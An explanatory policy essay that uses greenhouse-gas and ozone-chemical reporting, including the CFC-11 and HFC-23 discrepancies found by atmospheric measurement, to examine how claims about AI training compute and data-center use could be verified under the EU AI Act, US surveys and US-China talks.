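# What emissions measurement and verification suggests for verifying AI development claims

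## What are an emissions inventory, an AI development claim and a verified claim?

Measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) is the chain by which someone estimates a quantity, declares it, and lets somebody else check the declaration. Countries use it for greenhouse gases. Each government that belongs to the United Nations climate treaties compiles a national inventory, its own account of the country's emissions and removals by source and year, and submits it to the UN. (A removal is the reverse of an emission, as when a growing forest takes carbon dioxide out of the air.)

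Artificial intelligence has no such arrangement. Developers and states make claims about how much computing power they own, how much of it they used for a given model and what they have refrained from doing. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has worked on how a regulator or a rival government could check these claims, often using nuclear arms control as a precedent. Emissions reporting is a less obvious precedent, but it similarly involves a large number that the reporter calculates from its own records and that nobody else can read off a meter.

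### How an inventory entry comes about

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, writes the methods for emissions inventories. According to a primer to its guidelines (IPCC, 2008), the most common simple method is to calculate emissions by multiplying activity data by an emission factor. Activity data record how much of an activity people carried out, and the emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of that activity gives off.

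Suppose a country's power stations burned 10 million tonnes of coal last year and each tonne gives off 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (a round number for illustration). The inventory entry is 10 million × 2.4, or 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This figure comes from fuel records and chemistry, not from measuring the gas, so it is wrong if either is wrong. If the records leave out one plant that burned half a million tonnes of coal, the entry is 1.2 million tonnes too low.

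Compilers repeat this for each sub-category (such as cars within transport) across four sectors, which are energy, industry, land use and waste. They add up the emissions of each gas, then convert the totals to tonnes of CO2-equivalent by weighting each gas by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, over 100 years under current UN practice. Some sources need a different method. For example, landfill waste gives off gas for years after it is buried, so compilers use the guidelines' decay model. Under the rules, countries exclude fuel for international ships and aircraft from the total and report it separately.

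More than 250 authors wrote the 2006 IPCC guidelines, and reviewers sent in over 6,000 comments before anyone used the methods. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, countries have agreed to use IPCC guidelines when they report under the UN climate convention, and Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires every party to submit an inventory regularly. A country may use its own method where that suits its circumstances better, provided it documents the method and keeps the results consistent from year to year. The guidelines also grade methods into three tiers by level of detail.

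National compilers prepare the inventory, and the government submits it. Experts from other countries then review it but cannot impose penalties. Scientists outside the process compare some of the figures with physical measurements, such as measurements of gases in the air.

### Compute, and why verification proposals start there

Training produces an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well on example data. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both need compute, the computing power used for AI. People measure compute either as the total operations performed, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), or as the capacity to perform them, in FLOP per second. Training and inference run on AI chips, which are processors specialized for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs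 or Google's TPUs. Developers link thousands of chips into clusters and house the clusters in data centers, which supply power and cooling.

A rough compute estimate has the same form as the coal entry. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, assuming they reach 40% of that peak in practice. Chip-time corresponds to the tonnes of coal, and operations per chip-second correspond to the emission factor.

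An AI model also needs data and algorithms, but people can copy these at almost no cost and store them in a very small space, whereas chips are physical objects. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues for focusing on compute because of this difference. The most capable models require compute, and the amount used to train them had roughly doubled every six months over the previous decade. Inspectors can count and measure compute, and its owner can withhold it from others, which is much harder with an algorithm. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification scheme would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

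*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) prefers metering compute to metering electricity, because electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean intruding on activities unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for data centers, because secret data centers may be hard to find and developers will be able to spread one training run over many sites. This is in slight tension with the Advisory Board's argument that large-scale AI is "detectable", but the Board means that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A deliberately hidden cluster could still be hard to find.

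Compute is also a stand-in for what models can do, which is what governments worry about, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute is likely to hold indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defenses. The method also suits only large users. Baker and colleagues' working definition of "large-scale" is thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and a small group running a copy of a powerful model could fall well below that.

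### Four kinds of claim

Compute could help to check four kinds of claim. The simplest is about how much compute an actor has. This is a stock, measured by counting chips and their capacity on a given date, and it resembles a register of power stations more than an emissions figure. A claim about how much compute a given model used is closer to an emissions figure, since it adds up operations over a training run much as an inventory adds up tonnes over a year. Both claims are about quantities, so an outsider who makes an independent estimate can compare it with the declared number.

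A developer or state might instead claim that no training run exceeded a limit, or that an activity has stopped. For example, a company might say it has halted work on a model, or a country might say it has suspended large training runs. These negative claims are harder to establish. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the field's main challenges. One forbidden run is enough to refute a claim that no run exceeded a limit, but verifiers can't prove the claim by finding only permitted runs, because they may have missed a forbidden one.

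Emissions policy also sets limits, but there a total can show whether a limit was met. If a country promised to stay under 400 million tonnes and a sound inventory comes to 380 million, it kept its promise, regardless of which plants produced the emissions. A limit on training applies to each run separately. Ten runs of 3 × 10^25 operations and three runs of 10^26 both add up to 3 × 10^26, but only the three larger runs break a limit of 5 × 10^25. A verifier who knew only the total could not tell whether the limit had been broken.

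Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check the negative claim with arithmetic, which they and others call compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier confirms the entries, for instance by re-running part of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In an invented example, 20,000 chips have 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a forbidden run would need 10 million and the verifier has confirmed 35 million, the remaining 8.2 million are not enough. Scher and Thiergart call this argument "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying chip activity, and they expect most of the mechanisms they survey to need years of research before use.

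A claim that an activity has stopped would be easier to check if the chips then sat idle. If they were used for other work, the verifier would still have to know what that work was.

### Correctness and completeness

The chip-hour sum covers only the chips that the verifier knows about, a weakness that better registries would not fix. An undeclared site with 5,000 chips would add 10.8 million chip-hours over the same 90 days, enough for the forbidden run on its own. The claim could therefore be false even if every entry in the declared registry were true.

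Nuclear inspectors call the two tests correctness and completeness. As the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains, a state's declaration is correct if the state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and complete if the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Iraq is the standard example of the difference. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on facilities and material that states had declared. Inspectors could account for all of it without detecting the clandestine weapons program that came to light in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA acknowledges that its earlier system had "limited capability" to deal with completeness. The agency already had the legal right to apply safeguards to everything, but that right was of little use without a way to find what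 states had not declared.

The IPCC (2019) glossary defines an accurate emissions estimate as one that is not systematically above or below the true figure, as far as anyone can judge. Under IPCC guidance, a complete inventory includes all significant sources. A stated margin of error does not account for omissions. The IPCC points out that a survey that misses small plants can bias the result, while the uncertainty range expresses only random error. The same problem applies to a count of chips, because even a simple statement like "We have 100,000 chips" includes the negative claim that there are no others. A source missing from an emissions inventory is often just a gap in the data, but in AI verification the declarer may have hidden the missing item on purpose.

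Baker and colleagues, who adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses, split each test in two. On the side of correctness, a verifier asks whether the declared computation really took place as described, and then whether it obeyed the rules, since an honest declaration can describe a violation. On the side of completeness, the verifier asks whether known clusters did anything undeclared and whether there are clusters that nobody declared. A determined cheat will choose the weakest of the four points. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the lowest of the four chances, not their average. A regime with a 95% chance of exposing a false training record and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site gives about 20% protection. (The rule is approximate, and it leaves out a cheat who spreads small violations over several points.)

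A claim counts as verified here when someone other than the claimant has tested its accuracy and completeness to a level of confidence that the parties accept. That level will fall short of certainty. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a level that a verifier might consider sufficient. A verifier can gather some of the evidence without the claimant's help. Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence can reveal the broad shape of a state's computing and power infrastructure, but that detailed knowledge of its computations requires the state's cooperation.

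### The demand for verification in 2026

States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are limiting theirs, and companies face a similar problem with their competitors. Chip makers also have a commercial interest in verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers use AI chips, targeted checks could replace some country-wide export bans, and sales could rise.

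Employees of AI companies also published an open letter in 2026 calling on governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in August with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, but they recommended speeding up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement if they came to need one. They also noted that much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside the companies.

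Talks between the United States and China have moved faster than any means of checking what the two sides tell each other. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported plans for a government dialogue that would meet by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Officials also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A more basic obstacle, according to Lee and Hedlin's commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, is that leading developers in the two countries do not currently provide the information such a channel would carry. Lee and Hedlin expect binding,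 verifiable agreements to take a long time.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would hardly help verify this promise, which concerns who makes a decision rather than how much computing takes place. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today.

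Export controls create a more immediate need to know where chips are. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. The United States and nine partner countries had just signed a declaration that includes a commitment to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. These measures do not amount to support for international oversight. Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and when asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry objected to closed groupings in AI.

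*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group that includes Chinese and American researchers, examines how governance goals could become "concrete, checkable claims". The group cautions that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-center computation if they adopted them today, but probably could after roughly five years of serious effort.

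## When have independent measurements contradicted reported emissions?

Reviewers who check an emissions inventory against a country's own records cannot see what the records leave out, and a verifier with a registry of chips has the same problem. For some industrial gases, scientists can estimate total emissions without the records by measuring the air, where gas from undeclared factories mixes with gas from declared ones. In at least two cases, these estimates were far above what countries' reports implied.

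The two cases, involving the gases CFC-11 and HFC-23, arose mainly under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rather than under the UN climate treaties. Countries report their production of controlled chemicals to the Protocol's secretariat, and scientists can use those reports to estimate expected emissions.

### From concentrations to a global total

Monitoring stations on remote coasts and mountains sample air far from any factory, so their measurements represent a large part of the atmosphere. They measure a gas in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) explains how to convert these measurements into tonnes. Scientists know how much air the atmosphere contains, so they can calculate that a sudden release of 100,000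 tonnes of CFC-11 would raise the global average by about 4 ppt, or nearly 2%, which instruments would easily detect.

Sunlight slowly breaks CFC-11 down in the upper atmosphere. The calculation therefore has to include what disappeared during the year:

emissions = change in the atmospheric total + amount destroyed

In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere holds 5,500 kilotonnes of the gas and a molecule lasts 55 years on average. About 100 kilotonnes then disappear each year. If the total fell by only 40 kilotonnes in a year, sources must have released about 60 kilotonnes that year.

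The emissions estimate depends a good deal on the average lifetime, which is uncertain. A lifetime of 50 years would give 70 kilotonnes, and 60 years would give about 52. But the same error in the lifetime applies to every year, so the method is much better at detecting a change in emissions than at determining their exact level.

### The unexpected rise of CFC-11

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used mostly in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected these emissions to shrink as the remaining stock ran down.

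*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline in the global average concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by half, from 2.1 ppt a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. According to a simple model of the atmosphere, emissions had risen from 54 to 67 kilotonnes a year, an increase of 13 ± 5.

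A slower decline could have had other causes, and the team spent much of the paper trying to rule them out. Changes in high-altitude winds, for example, might have slowed the destruction of the gas. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, as expected if northern emissions had risen, and other long-lived gases showed no comparable change. In more detailed models with constant emissions, CFC-11 fell faster than it had at the monitoring stations. The winds did have some effect, and the team accepted that they might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

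Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. Demolished buildings should have released the gas first in the developed countries that used most of it in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and his co-authors concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also suggested that at least some of the CFC-11 came from eastern Asia. Air from Asia reaches the observatory in autumn. After 2012, the samples that were rich in CFC-11 were also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, a pattern that had not appeared before. Hawaii is too far from Asia for anyone to map the sources or estimate their size from these samples.

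### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Scientists needed stations much closer to the source to locate it. The stations at Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island, receive air that has passed over eastern China. Scientists used their readings in an atmospheric inversion, a calculation that works backward from concentrations to emissions.

They first subtract the background, the concentration in clean air, from each reading. This leaves the extra gas that the air picked up on its way. A computer model then uses weather data to retrace the air's path and calculates how much each square on a map would add to the reading for every tonne it emitted. The scientists also need a starting estimate for each square, called the prior, because a handful of stations cannot determine hundreds of unknown quantities. Finally, the computer adjusts the map until the readings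 it predicts come close to the real ones, with a penalty for moving far from the starting estimate.

For a single region, a common version of the calculation finds the emissions *x* that make this sum as small as possible:

(*y* − *hx*)² / *s*² + (*x* − *x*₀)² / *p*²

Here *y* is the extra gas at the station, *h* is how much each kilotonne of annual emissions would add there, and *x*₀ is the starting estimate. The uncertainty in the reading, including errors in the weather model, is *s*, and the uncertainty in the starting estimate is *p*.

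Suppose the starting estimate is 6 kilotonnes, give or take 3. The station measures 6 ppt of extra gas, and each kilotonne would add 0.5 ppt, so the measurements alone imply 12 kilotonnes. If the measurement uncertainty is 0.5 ppt, the inversion gives 11.4 kilotonnes, close to that figure. If the uncertainty is 3 ppt, it gives 7.2, close to the starting estimate. If no air from the region reaches the station, *h* is zero and the inversion returns the starting estimate. If a poorly covered country's inventory is used as the starting estimate, the inversion can therefore agree with the inventory without having tested it.

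To guard against this, the study that tracked eastern China's emissions up to 2019 used four inversion systems and tried two starting maps, one that distributed emissions by population and one that spread them evenly over the land. The results were consistent. The study also left out the parts of China whose emissions the two stations could barely detect.

Chipperfield and colleagues put the increase from eastern China at 7 ± 4 kilotonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017. This is about 60% of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. In Dialogue Earth, the researchers who traced the gas placed the increase mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest of the global increase. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Protocol, attributes this to insufficient station coverage.

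### What happened after the CFC-11 finding

The increase began in 2013. Montzka presented the uneven decline at two scientific meetings in 2016, when changes in air circulation were still a possible explanation. The team published its conclusion in May 2018, so the discrepancy took about five years to become public. The attribution to eastern China came in 2019, the same year that emissions were back at their earlier level. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that emissions fell by 18 ± 6 kilotonnes in a single year, to 52 kilotonnes.

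The measurements did not automatically trigger penalties. The treaty's members adopted decisions reminding each other of their reporting duties and asking the Protocol's expert panels for more information. China began inspections in late 2018, before anyone had published the regional estimate. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry rejected the finding about eastern China but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties for producers.

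Inspectors found much less illegal production than the air measurements implied. But when the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, surveyed Chinese foam companies, over 85% confirmed that they used CFC-11. The companies were apparently not a random sample of the industry, but the result supports the conclusion that the gas came from new production rather than from old foam.

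It is unclear how much the measurements contributed to the correction. Montzka and his co-authors think the decline probably stems from stronger enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere. But CFC-11 factories can also release CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, and Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of these two chemicals started to fall in about 2016 and 2017, so production may have been declining before the 2018 paper came out. Even so, Montzka called the episode a major test that the Protocol appears to have passed, according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado where he is a fellow.

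Atmospheric measurements also show only part of what the factories made. Only about 25% to 45% of the CFC-11 escapes while workers produce it and install the foam, and the rest stays in the foam for years. Total unreported production was therefore perhaps two to four times the extra emissions, and some of that CFC-11 has yet to reach any monitoring station.

### HFC-23 and a gap that remains open

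HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that factories create as an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical ingredient. Without controls, they generate 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. They can incinerate the HFC-23 instead of releasing it, so the relevant reports are mostly about how much gas the factories destroyed.

From 1995 to 2014, measured emissions agreed well with reports, with an average difference of 0.7 ± 1.0 kilotonnes a year. According to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Protocol's scientific panel, a few developing countries then reported destroying much more of the gas from 2015. Emissions should have dropped steeply, but they rose to 16.9 kilotonnes a year in 2018–2019, and the gap between measured and expected emissions reached about 15 kilotonnes. In 2023, measured emissions were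 14.2 ± 0.7 kilotonnes, which was 11.4 to 12.8 kilotonnes more than the reports accounted for.

The panel also compared regional estimates with what countries had declared:

| Area | Estimate from air measurements, 2023 (kilotonnes) | Reported emissions (kilotonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5.6 ± 0.7 | 0.9 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 0.23 ± 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Western Japan | 0.10 ± 0.07 | under 0.01 (all of Japan) |
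| North-western Europe | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.02 (for 2022) |
| Australia | 0.025 | 0.055 |

The Asian countries' figures come from their reports under the Montreal Protocol, and the other two from reports under the climate convention. Australia is the exception, since it reported about twice what the measurements suggest.

Eastern China accounts for roughly 40% of the global gap. All the regional estimates together cover only 43% of global emissions, even though the countries concerned generate 93% of the HFC-23 that governments report. Some of the missing gas could come from parts of China that the Korean station does not sample well, and some from countries such as India, Russia and the United States, for which nobody has made an atmospheric estimate since 2019.

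The cause is still unknown. Factories may have destroyed less than they reported, or there may be a source that nobody has identified. The panel has evidence that some of the destruction was real. If factories had destroyed nothing, and there were no other unexpected sources, the gap between measured and reported emissions would equal the destruction they claimed. Between 2015 and 2019, the gap was about 4 kilotonnes a year smaller than that. But total emissions in 2023 were still 1.1% of HCFC-22 production, whereas the reports imply 0.1% to 0.3%.

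Up to 2012, the expected figures drew on projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that rewarded emission cuts in developing countries and verified the destruction. Since then, they have relied on countries' own reports and on estimates. This change fits the theory that unverified reports overstate destruction, but it is far from proving it, especially as the gap did not open until 2015.

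Scientists had described the discrepancy in print by 2018, about three years after it began, and by 2022 they had traced part of it to eastern China. The CFC-11 discrepancy was corrected within a year or so of similar findings, but this one has not been. Emissions fell somewhat after 2019, but most of the gap remained in 2023. The treaty's members asked for scientific reports on the problem in 2023 and 2024, and the Protocol's technical and economic panel listed another report for September 2026 (TEAP, 2026).

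A loosely worded rule may be part of the reason. The Protocol banned CFC-11 production, so evidence of substantial new production was evidence of a violation. But countries promised to destroy the by-product HFC-23 only "to the extent practicable". The treaty's members have never defined this phrase or set reduction targets for the gas, the head of the Ozone Secretariat confirmed in Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Incinerators can destroy 99% or more of the gas, but it is unclear whether a country that destroys less has broken its promise. A country might still have to explain a false report, but only after someone showed that it was false.

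### Routine checks in the United Kingdom and Switzerland

The CFC-11 and HFC-23 cases came to light because researchers noticed anomalies, but scientists in the United Kingdom and Switzerland routinely make atmospheric estimates alongside the national inventory. The UK's weather service, the Met Office, runs its own inversion system, and the British government has helped pay for it and for measurements at Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland. British scientists have used this approach to estimate the country's methane and nitrous oxide emissions back to 1990. Swiss scientists published a test of their country's methane inventory in 2016.

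The comparison is mainly meant to help the people who compile the inventory. If the inventory and the air measurements differ, the compilers know which gas to check. An emission factor may be wrong, a source may be missing, or the air measurements themselves may be wrong. A government that funds a check on its own figures has more influence over the check than China has over a Korean station, but it also has less reason to dismiss the result.

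Discrepancies can persist despite routine checks. The HFC-23 estimate from measurements for north-western Europe, which covers the UK and six neighbors, is about seven times what those countries reported. The difference is small, at around 1% of the global gap. The panel does not say when the regional discrepancy began or what caused it, so nothing yet counts as a correction. The comparison was also slow. In September 2025, the panel had to compare measurements for 2023 with reports for 2022, the latest it had.

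Measurements can also support a country's declaration. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that China phased out CFC-12, another ozone-depleting chemical. Such a check benefits a country that has kept its promise, because its own report would not convince a skeptic.

### Conditions for a useful physical check

CFC-11 is close to an ideal case for independent measurement. It has no natural source, so any of it in the air came from human activity. Because it lasts long enough to mix around the world, a few dozen stations can measure the total from every source, declared or not, but there is no comparable way to measure the world's total computing.

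Carbon dioxide lacks the first of these advantages. Plants, soils and oceans take up and release far more of it each year than fossil fuels produce, and the amounts change with the season and the weather. A station downwind of a city measures carbon dioxide from both car exhausts and trees, and uncertainty about the trees' share can hide a moderate error in reported fossil emissions. Scientists can partly separate the two sources with carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that is present in living plants but has long since decayed in fossil fuels. However, the samples need special laboratory analysis, and relatively few stations collect them. Independent checks on fossil carbon dioxide therefore rely more on energy statistics than on atmospheric measurements.

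Who runs the stations also matters. China could not have switched off the instruments at Gosan or Hateruma, and two separate global networks, one American and one international, recorded the fall in CFC-11 after 2018. Coverage is harder to arrange, because a station must be downwind of the source and somebody must pay for it for decades. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the treaty's members were still discussing how to improve regional monitoring eight years after the CFC-11 paper.

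Finally, there has to be a published figure to compare with the measurement. The CFC-11 readings were alarming because countries had declared production close to zero. The figure also needs to cover the same area and period as the measurement. The HFC-23 comparison is weakest here because China reports one figure for the whole country, while Gosan mainly detects emissions from the east. The panel can therefore show that China's figure is too low, but not by how much.

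## What do AI developers have to report today, and who checks it?

AI developers declare very few figures that outsiders could test the way scientists tested the reports on CFC-11 and HFC-23. As of the end of 2026, the European Union requires them to record how much compute they used to train a model, but not to publish the number. US state laws mostly cover safety practices, such as how a company assesses risks and handles incidents. Safety reports may matter more to the public than a compute figure, but they contain no total that an outsider could compare with an independent estimate. The EU requirement is therefore closer to an emissions inventory, as are data centers' electricity reports, although those reports cover all computing and not just AI.

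### Reports on training compute

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A developer that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, training time and energy consumption. If the developer does not know the energy consumption, it may estimate it from the compute. That estimate cannot be used to check the compute figure, because any error in the compute figure carries over to it.

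The documentation that the EU AI Act requires stays with the developer until a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, asks for it. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but not how much compute they used for training. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

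The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The illustrative run described earlier, at about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, would exceed this threshold. Separate guidelines explain which operations count and how much error an estimate may contain. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models, again without compute figures. Their developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

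Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a company gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for a false compute figure. Reviewers of emissions inventories have no comparable power. But the Commission would first have to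 find out that the compute figure was false, and testing a finished model gives only a rough idea of how much compute went into it.

So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the Act's criteria and to have drafted the documentation. It has also set up a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

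*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. They favor strict enforcement, but they are right about the compute figure, which comes from the developer's own records. For now, an employee is probably more likely than an inspection to expose a false figure.

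The United States briefly had a rule that was closer to an inventory. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and report the location and total capacity of very large computing clusters. The cluster reports would have given the government a partial record of how much compute existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

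In China, companies must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before they offer certain generative AI services to the public. The country's internet regulator publishes a list of registered services. The industry ministry publishes a national total for computing capacity. That total is a physical quantity, but it is not broken down by developer, so it cannot be used to check any one company's claims.

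### Reports on data-center electricity

Under EU rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy consumption, IT power, water use and reuse of waste heat every year. (IT power is the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other facility loads.) Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. A high-end AI chip and its share of the server use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts is enough for only about 350 chips. The rules should therefore cover any civilian cluster with thousands of chips, the size that concerns Baker and colleagues.

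The figures go into a European database, but the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. Member states decide the penalties. Operators do not have to report how much of their electricity went to AI, so a site that trains models can look much like one that stores photographs in the figures.

The United States has no equivalent yet. On 27 November, the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking just under nine hours to prepare. The first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026. A campus of several buildings with shared power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*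 (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

The notice does not specify whether companies would have to answer. In April, after Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for a mandatory survey, the Energy Information Administration (2026) told Warren that it planned one. It wanted to run voluntary pilots first, and identified 196 companies for the first three, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The pilot questions cover annual electricity consumption, power generated on site, server metrics and power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A site that uses 500 gigawatt-hours a year with a ratio of 1.25 delivers 400 gigawatt-hours to its computers, and this second figure is more useful for estimating computing.

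The agency would publish only aggregates, under a federal law on confidential statistics. The law also bars the government from using individual answers for non-statistical purposes such as enforcement. The survey could therefore improve the national total, but a regulator could not look up a site's answer to check an AI company's claims about the site.

Until the survey starts, the US total for data center electricity use comes from a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. The latest edition of the laboratory's report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), combines data on shipments of computing equipment with each device's annual electricity use,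 then simulates the cooling. This is essentially activity data multiplied by an emission factor, except that outsiders do the calculation. Smith and colleagues expect the share to reach 11.8% by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Unlike with HFC-23, there is no declared total to compare with the independent estimate.

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, sent data-center projects a survey of more than 250 questions this year on the governor's orders, and 95% of them responded. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers on energy, water, noise and location. By 3 December, the developers of only six had said they were open to this, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks exact locations may be part of the problem, and will now ask for the county instead. More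 developers may agree, but they face little pressure to do so because the state will not name those that refuse. Most are apparently willing to give a government these figures in confidence, which is also how the EU collects them.

A bill in Congress would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the reports except for confidential business information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the bill has been in committee since June but may get more attention when Democrats take over the House in January. Federal energy regulators have also approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒. The register would have an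 advantage over a survey because utilities have their own meter readings.

### Reports on safety practices

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The illustrative run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations would count under the EU's rules but not under New York's.

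The number of operations determines whether the law applies, but it is not among the main items that developers have to report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions and explaining whether the law covers them. The advice is sensible, but the figure may stay in the company's files. A developer that underestimated its compute might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report, and the state would have no declaration to question.

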